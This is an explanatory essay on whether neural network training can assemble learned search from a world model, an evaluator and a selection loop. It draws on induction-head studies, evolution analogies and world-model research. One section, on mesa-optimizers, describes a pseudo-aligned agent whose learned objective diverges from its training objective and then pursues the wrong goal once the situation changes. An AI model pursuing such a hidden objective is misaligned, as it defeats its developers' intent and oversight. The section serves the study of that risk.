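# World model, evaluator and selection loop: can learned search be built from parts that are useful on their own?

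## What internal search is and which parts it needs

Internal search is computation inside a trained system that generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and outputs one that scores well. Chess programs have searched for decades, but programmers wrote their search procedures by hand. Whether a neural network could learn such a procedure from training alone is a separate question.

Planning systems usually combine three parts. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from a state, or from a state and an action. An evaluator is any learned component that scores a state, an action, a plan or an answer. A selection loop produces several candidates, has them scored and keeps the best, once or repeatedly. Training works by small improvements, so some people have long doubted that it could assemble all three parts if each is useful only with the others.

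### Training, policy, reward and value

In a simple example, an agent (any system that observes and acts) is at a junction in a maze. If it goes left, it leaves the maze on its third step, and if it goes right, it leaves on its fifth. Going straight ahead leads to a trapdoor that ends the run. After each step, the environment sends the agent a number called the reward, which here is 1 for leaving the maze and 0 otherwise. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, such as "at this junction, go left".

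Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It measures how well the network's outputs do, computes which small change to each parameter would improve that measure, makes all the changes together, and repeats. If the agent goes left and soon collects its reward, the next update makes "left" slightly more probable at junctions that look like this one. The update does not specify how the network should arrive at "left". Sutton and Barto note in the 2018 edition of their textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) that a policy may be a simple lookup table or may involve extensive computation such as a search. A network that searches therefore still has a policy, which it computes by searching.

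Rewards often arrive long after the choice that earned them, so many agents learn to estimate them in advance. A value function is an evaluator that estimates expected future reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook by Kevin Murphy, builds the definition on the return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the exit is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to an agent about to go left and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 to one about to go right. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. At the junction, Q is 0.81 for left, 0.66 for right and 0 for ahead. V depends on the agent's habits: 0.81 if it always goes left, about 0.73 if it tosses a fair coin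 between left and right.

An agent with an accurate Q can compare three numbers and go left without knowing where left leads. V gives values for squares, not actions, so an agent with only V needs a model to work out which square each action leads to. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player, for example, keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning for every board position, starting at 0.5 wherever the game is undecided. To move, it looks up the positions that its possible moves would produce and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. It then shifts the estimate for the earlier position a fraction of the way towards the estimate for the later one. The table is the evaluator, and the rules of the game serve as a world model, which the player uses to look one move ahead.

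### Why good behaviour does not show search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective. The system itself must represent that objective explicitly.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of something that fails the definition. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing by searching through possible designs and choosing this one. The same may be true of the maze agent. Gradient descent searched through parameter settings, and the result may be a fixed rule that matches "left" to a certain pattern of walls.

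A behavioural definition would count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. The bottle cap passes this test without being an optimizer. Daniel Filan argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the test also misses some real optimizers. Suppose the agent finds the exit by search and opens the door, but a timer would otherwise have opened it at the same moment. The test would not count the agent as optimizing, because the door would have been open anyway.

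The practical difficulty for machine learning is that two networks can behave identically throughout training even though one searches and the other relies on a large stock of heuristics (rules of thumb). Hubinger made this point on the podcast AXRP and added that the two networks may start to behave differently as soon as the situation changes. Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. They clearly behave as if winning were their objective, but Hubinger guessed that they contained mostly heuristics and little search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and in this sense even a brick has one.

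Even behaviour that looks like deliberation does not settle whether a network searches internally. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Its designers gave it no explicit world model. Networks of this type still outperform MuZero, which plans with a learned model, and they do better when they get extra computation before acting. Bush and colleagues accepted that complex heuristics might explain this behaviour, so they set three conditions to check inside the network: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. This standard is looser than a textbook search procedure because it doesn't specify how the network makes its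 predictions.

If search is defined by mechanism, nobody can tell whether a system searches just by watching its behavior. Despite this drawback, it is the right definition for a question about training, where the dispute is over which mechanisms gradient descent can build.

### One decision at the junction

Now suppose the agent at the junction does search. Its selection loop lists three candidates: left, ahead and right. The world model takes the current state and each candidate, and predicts that the moves lead to the first square of the left corridor, the trapdoor and the first square of the right corridor, respectively. The evaluator gives these places values of 0.9, 0 and 0.73. None of the moves earns an immediate reward, so the loop discounts each value by one step, to 0.81, 0 and 0.66, and selects "left".

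| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Selection loop, when proposing | The current state | Several candidate actions or plans |
| World model | A state and one candidate | The predicted next state, often with its reward |
| Evaluator | A predicted state | A number |
| Selection loop, when keeping | The candidates with their scores | One candidate, or a fresh round of proposals |

After the step, the agent usually observes its surroundings and runs the whole procedure again from its new position. Textbooks call this decision-time planning. It is a form of lookahead, which means choosing an action by computing the predicted consequences of the alternatives.

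Some recent systems keep these jobs in separate components. *Robo-Cortex* (2026) describes a robot agent in which a planner proposes N short action sequences, a world model predicts a brief future for each, and a model that handles both images and text scores the predictions by expected progress towards the goal. The robot executes the selected plan and repeats the process. *Schema* (2026) separates the parts further. A language model writes a program that simulates its environment and a separate test that recognises the target situation. It then picks a search procedure from a menu, or writes its own, and limits the computation. It can reuse the simulator with a different target, or the target with a different search procedure.

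The parts can also partly replace one another. If the world model could follow every path to the exit or the trapdoor, the agent could add up the predicted rewards and would need no learned evaluator. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and with three choices at every step there are 59,049 sequences of ten moves. A good evaluator lets the search stop after a step or two and use an estimate in place of everything beyond. The limit on search is tight in robotics because every candidate requires a run of the world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that this caps how many candidates a robot can consider between actions.

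The move a search chooses can also depend on what the loop treats as a candidate. Murphy gives a two-step problem in which going up leads by chance to one of two places, and the right second move depends on which. A search over fixed pairs of moves finds an expected reward of 15 for every pair that starts with up and 20 for every pair that starts with down, so it goes down. With the same world model and rewards, a search over plans that can respond to what the agent sees after its first move finds one that starts with up and guarantees 30.

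### Where standard algorithms put the parts

The simplest complete planner is random shooting. It samples action sequences at random, uses the model to predict the reward for each, and picks the best.

Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort more selectively. It builds a tree of possible futures through many simulated runs, each of which goes through four stages:

- From a state that it has visited before, the run picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Here Q is the average result of that action so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often earlier runs tried the action there, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected actions.
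- The world model supplies a next state.
- The run continues from there until it reaches a new state or a depth limit, where a value function estimates the rest.
- The result travels back up the tree and updates the averages.

After ten runs from the junction, left might average 0.7 over six tries, right 0.6 over three, and ahead 0 over one. With c = 0.5, the formula gives about 1.01 for left, 1.04 for right and 0.76 for ahead, so the next run goes right, although left has the better average. When the runs are over, the agent takes the action that looks best.

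AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go at expert level, runs this procedure with the rules of the game as its model and a trained network as its evaluator. The same network also proposes promising moves. MuZero learns its model as well as its evaluator. In both programs, engineers wrote the selection loop.

A*, a classic method for finding routes, keeps a list of partial paths and always extends the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. In a maze, the estimate might be the straight-line distance to the exit. The world model is a map of which squares are adjacent, the sum is the evaluation, and the ordered list determines which path to extend next. Neither the map nor the estimate has to be learned, so A* can have every part of a search without any training.

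In best-of-N sampling, a common technique with language models, the model writes N complete answers to a question, an evaluator scores each, and a few lines of code return the highest-scoring one. This resembles random shooting without the prediction step. The evaluator judges the finished answer itself, such as a proof, so there is no later state to predict. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value also works without a separate world model, because the action's consequences are already included in the Q-value.

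The claim that search needs three parts applies to planning over consequences. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is wider because it also allows a search over outputs. A network that internally drafted several answers and kept the best would meet that definition with only an evaluator and a selection loop. Learned search may also not divide neatly into these parts. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, notes that people often reason about the constraints on a problem instead of listing and scoring solutions.

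### Whose objective the search pursues

If training produced a network that searches, there would be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the searching network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix they use as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among networks. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network's own search selects among outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training.

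The evaluator's objective can differ from the training objective without any sign of it during training. If every exit door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward, so training does not favor one over the other. Suppose the agent then comes to a junction in a new maze, with a blue door at the end of the left corridor and a red barrier in the right one. If its evaluator learned to score redness, the agent will walk to the barrier, even though the world model predicts both corridors correctly and the selection loop compares them correctly. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, and they call the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem.

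In the new maze, an agent that ran on memorised turns might get lost, but the searching agent keeps all its skill and applies it to the wrong target. This is why the possibility of learned search matters for safety. In a handwritten search, the target is easy to find. It is the evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search and the coordinates of the destination in A*, and a programmer can redirect the search by changing it. *Searching for Search* acknowledges that nobody yet knows what form the target would take in a search that a network had learned. The worry also assumes that a system which searches will pursue something coherent. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption openly and think it reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

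## The argument that the parts are useless until all are present

The argument against learned search has four steps:

1. Search improves an agent's choices only if its world model, evaluator and selection loop all work.
2. Until all three work, none of them earns the agent any reward.
3. Gradient descent finds an algorithm only if a path of small changes leads to it and performance roughly improves along the way.
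4. Training is therefore unlikely to produce search, however well search would perform once it existed.

The second step, the joint-requirement claim, is that each part is useless without the others. If the maze agent acquired a perfect world model and nothing else, it could predict that going straight ahead leads to a trapdoor, but it would have no evaluator to score the trapdoor as bad and no procedure for comparing it with the alternatives. It would make the same turns as before, so training would not strengthen the world model.

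The third step comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who use the term reachability for how hard it is for a training process to find a given algorithm. Almost all current training methods are local, meaning that they move from the current network to a slightly different one that performs better. Such a method can miss an excellent algorithm if all similar algorithms perform badly. Training can therefore reach a learned search procedure only if performance rises approximately steadily along some path to it. How rough the path can be depends on how well training escapes local optima, which are settings that every small change makes worse. Hubinger and colleagues add that a significant portion of a search algorithm might have to be present before performance improves at all.

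The same paper explains why training would favour search if it could get there. Suppose the training environment contains N different mazes and each needs its own policy. The training process has a total effort P, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) of this on building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and spreads the rest over the N mazes as tuning. Each maze then benefits from

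(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. One more bit of search ability helps in every maze, while the tuning it displaces would have been split N ways, so it is worth having as long as it costs fewer than N bits to build. With 1,000 mazes, search is a bargain even at 900 bits for each bit of search. But this calculation compares finished networks. Gradient descent follows the local slope, and if the first 900 bits of construction improve nothing, the slope does not point towards search.

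### A payoff that depends on all three parts

Suppose an agent has four actions, of which one pays 1 and the others pay nothing. Let m, e and s be the chances that the world model, the evaluator and the selection loop work, each between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. If all three work, the agent finds the paying action. If any of them fails, it chooses at random and is right a quarter of the time. Its expected payoff is

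mes + (1 − mes)/4 = 1/4 + (3/4)mes.

Training changes s in proportion to the gradient of the payoff with respect to s, which is (3/4)me. If either m or e is zero, this gradient is zero and the selection loop does not improve, even if the other part is perfect. If any two of m, e and s are zero, none of the three improves.

Real networks start from random parameters, so it may be fairer to start each part at 0.01. If all three parts grow together, each follows du/dt = (3/4)u², and going from u₀ to 1 takes (4/3)(1/u₀ − 1) units of time. From 0.01, that is 132 units. The first 120 units bring the parts only to 0.1, where the payoff is 0.25075, barely better than guessing. In the last 1.3 units, the payoff rises from 0.34 to 1. Someone watching only the payoff would see almost no change for most of the run, then a sudden success.

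The delay depends heavily on the starting point and on how many parts the payoff multiplies together:

| Parts that must all work | Time to reach 1 from 0.01 | Time to reach 1 from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 132 | 12 |
| 4 | 6,666 | 66 |

Suppose a mediocre world model and a mediocre evaluator already exist because they were useful for other things, so m and e are both 0.5. Even if m and e never improve, s rises from 0.01 to 1 in about 5.3 units.

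These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real networks, whose planning may not even divide into separate parts. The result depends on the second premise, that a part is useless by itself, which the formula assumes by multiplying m, e and s. A small change to the formula removes most of the difficulty. Suppose we add a term of 0.1m for the world model alone, perhaps because the agent gets some credit for predicting its next observation. At the start, the slope from this term is more than 1,000 times steeper than the slope from search. The world model then reaches 1 in at most 9.9 units, the other two parts need at most 6.1 more, and the total falls from 132 to 16 or less.

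### The same argument in biology

The biochemist Michael Behe made a similar argument about evolution in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996). He called a system irreducibly complex if removing any one of its parts makes it effectively stop working. Behe argued that gradual evolution could not produce such a system directly, because a precursor missing any part would not work, and natural selection can only favour what works.

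The geneticist Hermann Muller had described a way around this problem in 1918, in a passage quoted by TalkOrigins, a website that answers creationist arguments. Muller wrote that many features were "originally merely an asset" and became necessary later, when other features changed and came to depend on them. He therefore expected very many mutations, if not most, to be lethal. In 1996 H. Allen Orr explained the same idea using two parts. Part A does some job, perhaps badly. Part B is added because it helps, although A can work without it. Then A changes in a way that makes B indispensable.

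TalkOrigins illustrates this with a bridge of three stones placed side by side. Someone lays a flat stone across the top and then removes the middle stone underneath. The bridge now fails if it loses any of its three remaining stones, but people could cross it at every stage of construction.

Behe's test applies to a finished system, but the argument about evolution depends on the system's history. Likewise, the first premise about search does not establish the second. Removing the evaluator from AlphaZero would ruin its play, but that is no evidence that an evaluator is useless to a network that does not yet search. Muller's answer only describes a possible route, so anyone who applies it to search still has to say what the simpler working system was.

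Behe's claim also covered only direct routes, in which a system gets better at the same job using the same mechanism. But parts can also change jobs, and Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, introduced that word for features that are useful now but that natural selection did not build for their current role. Live Science's *Exaptation* gives the example of feathers, which first appeared on dinosaurs that could not fly and so must have originally served some other purpose.

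In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested these ideas on computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations received extra processing time, which let them reproduce faster. The hardest operation was EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The original program could copy itself but perform none of the nine.

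| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more variants, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million when all nine operations were rewarded. The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, each with a different choice of unrewarded operations. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so although the populations needed some stepping stones, no particular one was essential.

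In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed the ability. By Behe's test it was irreducibly complex. Yet 22 of those 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler operations, and all but one of the newly evolved instructions among the 35 had appeared before any program in that line could perform EQU. The mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU disabled a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

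The experiment supports the conditional part of the argument against learned search, because the complex ability never appeared when intermediate stages were not rewarded. It did appear when they were. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler operations had biased the experiment, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediates. For learned search, the training task would have to make the intermediate stages useful.

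Gradient descent has one clear advantage over these evolving programs, whose mutations are random and mostly useless or harmful. It computes a direction of improvement for all the parameters at once, so it can follow very slight slopes unless noise from randomly sampled training data obscures them. In the payoff example, the initial slope of 0.000075 is tiny but already points the right way, whereas a slope of exactly zero would give no direction.

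### Induction heads, a circuit that needs several parts

Researchers have watched one mechanism of this kind form in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that helps the network continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Captain Plimpton" has already appeared and "Captain" appears again, the head raises the probability that "Plimpton" comes next.

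This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer labels each token with the one before it, so "Plimpton" is labelled as following "Captain". The induction head in a later layer finds a token whose label matches the current token and copies that token to the output. Each head seems useless without the other, which is the joint-requirement claim on a small scale. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the natural presumption that neither head on its own reduces the loss, the error that training tries to minimise.

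Induction heads form anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that Olsson and colleagues (2022) found them appearing abruptly in a narrow window of training, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The timing varies with the data. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models with about a billion active parameters, and at about 6 billion in a model trained on a different dataset.

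To see how the parts affect one another, Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on a matching task. Each example showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of the same character as one of the first two, which the network had to label. The labels changed between examples, so memorising them did not help. At first the networks learned only to guess one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five possible labels. The loss levelled off for a while, then fell suddenly, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

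The researchers then repeated the training with some computations fixed at their correct form from the start, a method they call clamping.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
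| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth decline with no plateau |

Supplying the first head's attention pattern without the rest of its computation changed little. Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to cause the sudden drop: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. They reproduced the effect in a toy model that learns three vectors whose product must match a target. When all three vectors are free to change, the loss stays flat and then drops, but when two are fixed, the third improves smoothly from the beginning. As in the payoff example, a joint requirement causes a long delay, and providing some parts in advance shortens or removes it.

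Olsson and colleagues had found a related result by building the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this change gave one-layer models an ability to learn from earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and made the transition come earlier in deeper models.

Ordinary training starts without any finished parts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how the circuit can still form. They reduced it to three adjustable numbers, which control the previous-token head, the matching step and the output, and started all three at zero. Learning would fail from that start in the payoff example. It works here because even an untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of everything it can attend to.

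Suppose the network sees N pairs of items and labels, followed by an item whose label it must give. The three numbers then grow in a fixed order:

- The output comes first. The average contains the correct label, heavily diluted, so passing it on reduces the error a little. This takes time proportional to N.
- The matching step comes next. The untrained first layer also averages, and each position sees only itself and what came before. A label in fourth place therefore gets a quarter of its average from the item just before it, while a label in sixth place gets only a sixth from that same item. The right label carries the strongest trace of its item, and the second layer can learn to look for that trace. The signal is so faint that this stage takes time proportional to N².
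- The previous-token head comes last. With the other two in place, sharper labels bring a large improvement, and it forms quickly.

Muşat and colleagues proved that, for a simplified transformer with idealised inputs, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the total time when N is large, and their training runs agreed. The output part of the circuit is of some use while the other two parts are still untrained, and that makes the matching step worth learning. The claim that the parts are useless until all are present therefore fails for this circuit, even though the finished mechanism needs every part.

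Training also makes progress during the long plateau. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that contribute most to induction heads and found them spread evenly across the whole run. Examples from much earlier or later also worked when the researchers moved them into the period around the sudden change, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that period. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training has made no progress on a mechanism with several parts.

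A part can also develop with the help of a mechanism that does a different job. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the matching task so that each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. The network could now read the answer from the examples shown, or use what it had memorised to pick the right label among them. It first learned to read the answer from the examples, using induction heads, and later switched to the memory-based strategy. Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, and only the first layer changed its role. Singh and colleagues found that the induction strategy could not emerge quickly on its own and depended on the slow development of the memory-based one. This is close to exaptation, except that the two uses developed side by side. The later loss of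 the induction strategy also shows that training can produce a mechanism without keeping it.

Induction heads are relatively easy for training to reach. The circuit is only two layers deep, ordinary text contains many repeated phrases that it helps predict, and an untrained attention head already returns a useful average. Search has no obvious counterpart to that average. Averaging the predicted outcomes of all its actions would not help an agent choose between them, so early in training a world model or an evaluator would have to be rewarded for some other use.

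## World models that are useful without any search

Several things can improve a neural network's world model step by step before it is accurate enough to plan with, because a predictor can reduce the training loss or raise the reward even when nothing plans with it. The LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* asks what would drive this improvement in agents in general.

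### Prediction as the training task

The simplest case is a language model. It is trained to predict the next token, so better prediction lowers its loss immediately, even without an evaluator or a selection loop. Learning to predict text can also teach a network about things that the text only reflects. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the writer liked the product, and predicted this as well as the best methods of the time.

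### Filling in what the agent cannot see

Designers train language models to predict. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) tested whether a predictor would develop when the objective did not include prediction. At each step, the agent saw the real environment only with probability p. Otherwise it saw the output of a second network, which generated a substitute observation from the previous observation (real or generated) and the agent's last action. The policy received no signal indicating whether an observation was real or generated. The researchers trained both networks together, using only the total reward.

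One task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. Agents could still do this when they saw only 10% of the frames, and succeeded about half the time when they saw 5%. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it, then moved them to the real task. Some of these policies swung the pole up and balanced it for a while. The method could produce better training environments than a same-sized network trained directly to predict, but this advantage disappeared when the direct predictor was ten times wider. When agents saw most of the frames, they did not need the second network, and it did not learn the dynamics.

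The predictors were accurate only where the task required it. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical network reliably predicted the results of moves down and to the right but not in the other directions, which was enough for the task. Agents performed almost as well using networks with a different architecture, even though those networks' outputs had no recognisable relation to the next observation.

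Freeman and colleagues gave the agent a separate network whose output had the same format as an observation, so reward only had to determine what that network computed. But the agent had no selection loop and did not compare predicted futures. For world models, this is a direct counterexample to the claim that the parts are useful only together.

### Better features for a value function

Even an agent that sees everything relevant can gain from learning to predict. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called MR.Q that learns a predictor and never looks ahead with it. It works as follows:

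1. An encoder turns the current state into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second encoder combines this with an action to make a state-action embedding.
2. A linear predictor takes the state-action embedding and outputs the next state's embedding, the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. Training applies these parts to short recorded sequences. It encodes only the first real state, then feeds each predicted embedding back in, together with the action that the agent actually took next. The encoders and the predictor change to reduce the errors along the way.
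4. A value function learns Q from the state-action embedding, and a policy learns to choose actions with high Q. Neither of them adjusts the encoders.
5. To act, the agent encodes the current state and runs the policy. It makes no predictions.

Features that are good for predicting should also be good for estimating value. Suppose a linear formula gives both the reward and the next embedding. Applying it repeatedly gives the reward after one step, two steps and so on, and the discounted sum of these rewards is also a linear function of the embedding. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in this linear setting, calculating value from the model gives the same solution as learning it in the ordinary way. The error in the value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the errors in predicted reward and predicted embedding. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so the guarantee is weak unless the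 predictions are very accurate. MR.Q departs from the theory by using a non-linear value function, because a linear one scored much worse.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q with the same settings on 118 tasks from four benchmarks. It had the best average score on both versions of a simulated robot-control benchmark, one using body measurements and the other images. It came slightly behind a specialised agent on separate locomotion tasks. On Atari games it lost to DreamerV3, whose model has 40 times more parameters. The researchers removed prediction to measure what it contributed, and trained the encoders on the value function's errors instead. In another test they kept prediction but trained the model to predict only one step ahead.

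| Benchmark | What a score of 1 means | Change without predictive training | Change with one-step prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | The score of TD3, an older agent | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| Robot control from body measurements | The maximum reward | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Robot control from images | The maximum reward | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Atari | Human performance | −0.78 | −0.33 |

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that better features may be the most valuable result of learning a model, even in agents that plan. They acknowledge that search might clearly help only in more complex settings such as Go, so their benchmarks may favour this conclusion. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found MR.Q's predictor about as accurate as the one in TD-MPC2, an agent that does search, although simply adding search to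 MR.Q lowered its scores.

### Practice in imagination

A world model can also generate experience for the agent to learn from. Richard Sutton introduced this idea around 1990 in a method called Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its value estimates and its model, then updates the value estimates several more times using transitions from the model.

Suppose the maze agent starts with no knowledge, happens to go left and leaves the maze on its third step. A basic update passes value back one step at a time. If each update moves an estimate all the way to its new target, the first run gives the last step a value of 1, a second run gives the middle step 0.9, and only a third run gives "left" at the junction its correct value of 0.81. With a model, the agent can make the second and third updates without walking the route again. When it next reaches the junction, it just picks the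 action with the highest Q.

The Dreamer agents rely much more heavily on imagined practice. According to *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control, DreamerV3 trains its policy and value function entirely on imagined trajectories. Its world model compresses each observation into a compact state and learns to predict the next state and the reward. From a starting state, the policy chooses actions and the world model predicts the resulting states and rewards. The value function learns to estimate the imagined returns, and the policy learns to increase them. DreamerV3's predecessor, DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), can run 2,500 such trajectories at once on a single graphics processor because it does not need to generate images. The world model stays fixed while the policy and value function learn, so their errors do not affect it.

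Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* calls this background planning, and notes that DreamerV3 was the first method to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. The trained policy acts without comparing imagined alternatives. Selection happened during training, when the base optimizer gradually made the more successful actions more likely. A world model and an evaluator can therefore be very useful together even if the agent has no selection loop.

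An agent can also act faster if it doesn't imagine futures first. *SearchWorld* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a drone to look for objects in a city, first by imitating experts and then by improving its movements with imagined trajectories of eight steps. Once trained, the policy acts without imagining trajectories and takes 0.31 seconds per step. It succeeded in 23.8% of trials, compared with 19.5% for the next best system. WMNav, which predicts the outcomes of actions as it navigates, took 4.5 seconds per step and succeeded in 8%, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

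The same world model can serve goals that had no part in its training. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let Dreamer agents explore out of curiosity and similar drives, then trained policies for specific tasks inside the resulting models. The task rewards influenced neither the exploration nor the world model. On 25 simulated control tasks, many of the exploration methods led to policies as good as those of agents trained for the tasks from the start. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, the best method reached 51% of the performance of agents trained for the task from the start.

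### What a competent policy reveals

In all these agents, the designers either trained a predictor or made room for one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether a sufficiently capable agent must learn a model even without this help. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules stay the same, the agent can see its full state, and every state is reachable from every other.
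- The agent receives a goal as an input and does not choose actions at random.
- Goals may be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

Under these assumptions, an experimenter can use the agent's choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose a stiff door in the maze opens on 30% of pushes. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that depends on its first move. If it moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in its next ten pushes. If it moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A good agent goes right when k is 2, because the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, and left when k is 3, because the door has a 65% chance of opening three times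 or fewer. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on about 30% of pushes. They can repeat this for every state and action without looking inside the agent.

If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.1 at a depth of 51 sub-goals and 0.05 at 201. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound for the same event doesn't fall to 0.1 until a depth of 501. The bound can be almost useless for rare events. When the probability is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also proved that it may be impossible to infer anything about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

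The experiments tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

None of this shows that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues state that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent might not use for planning. An agent would satisfy the theorem even if it only looked up its actions in an enormous precomputed table of the best action for every situation and goal. An experimenter could recover the environment from that agent's choices, but the experimenter would be the one turning those choices into predictions. Li and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where a lookup table could predict every position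 perfectly but it would be unhelpful to say that the table had a model of the game.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below one half. Its proof shows the gap between knowledge and search especially clearly. An optimal agent has to know which bet is more likely to win when it makes its first move, but it never has to compare routes. After that move it can act at random, because the goals set no time limit and it will eventually try the relevant action often enough.

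Another objection is to the demand for competence at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal fails to meet this standard once the goals are deep enough. They instead test the agent on one transition at a time. If it performs perfectly on the goals for a transition at depth 50, its choices determine that transition's probability to within about 0.01. For transitions on which the agent fails the test, a model reconstructed from its behaviour will differ from the real environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that competence with certain actions implies a model of those actions only.

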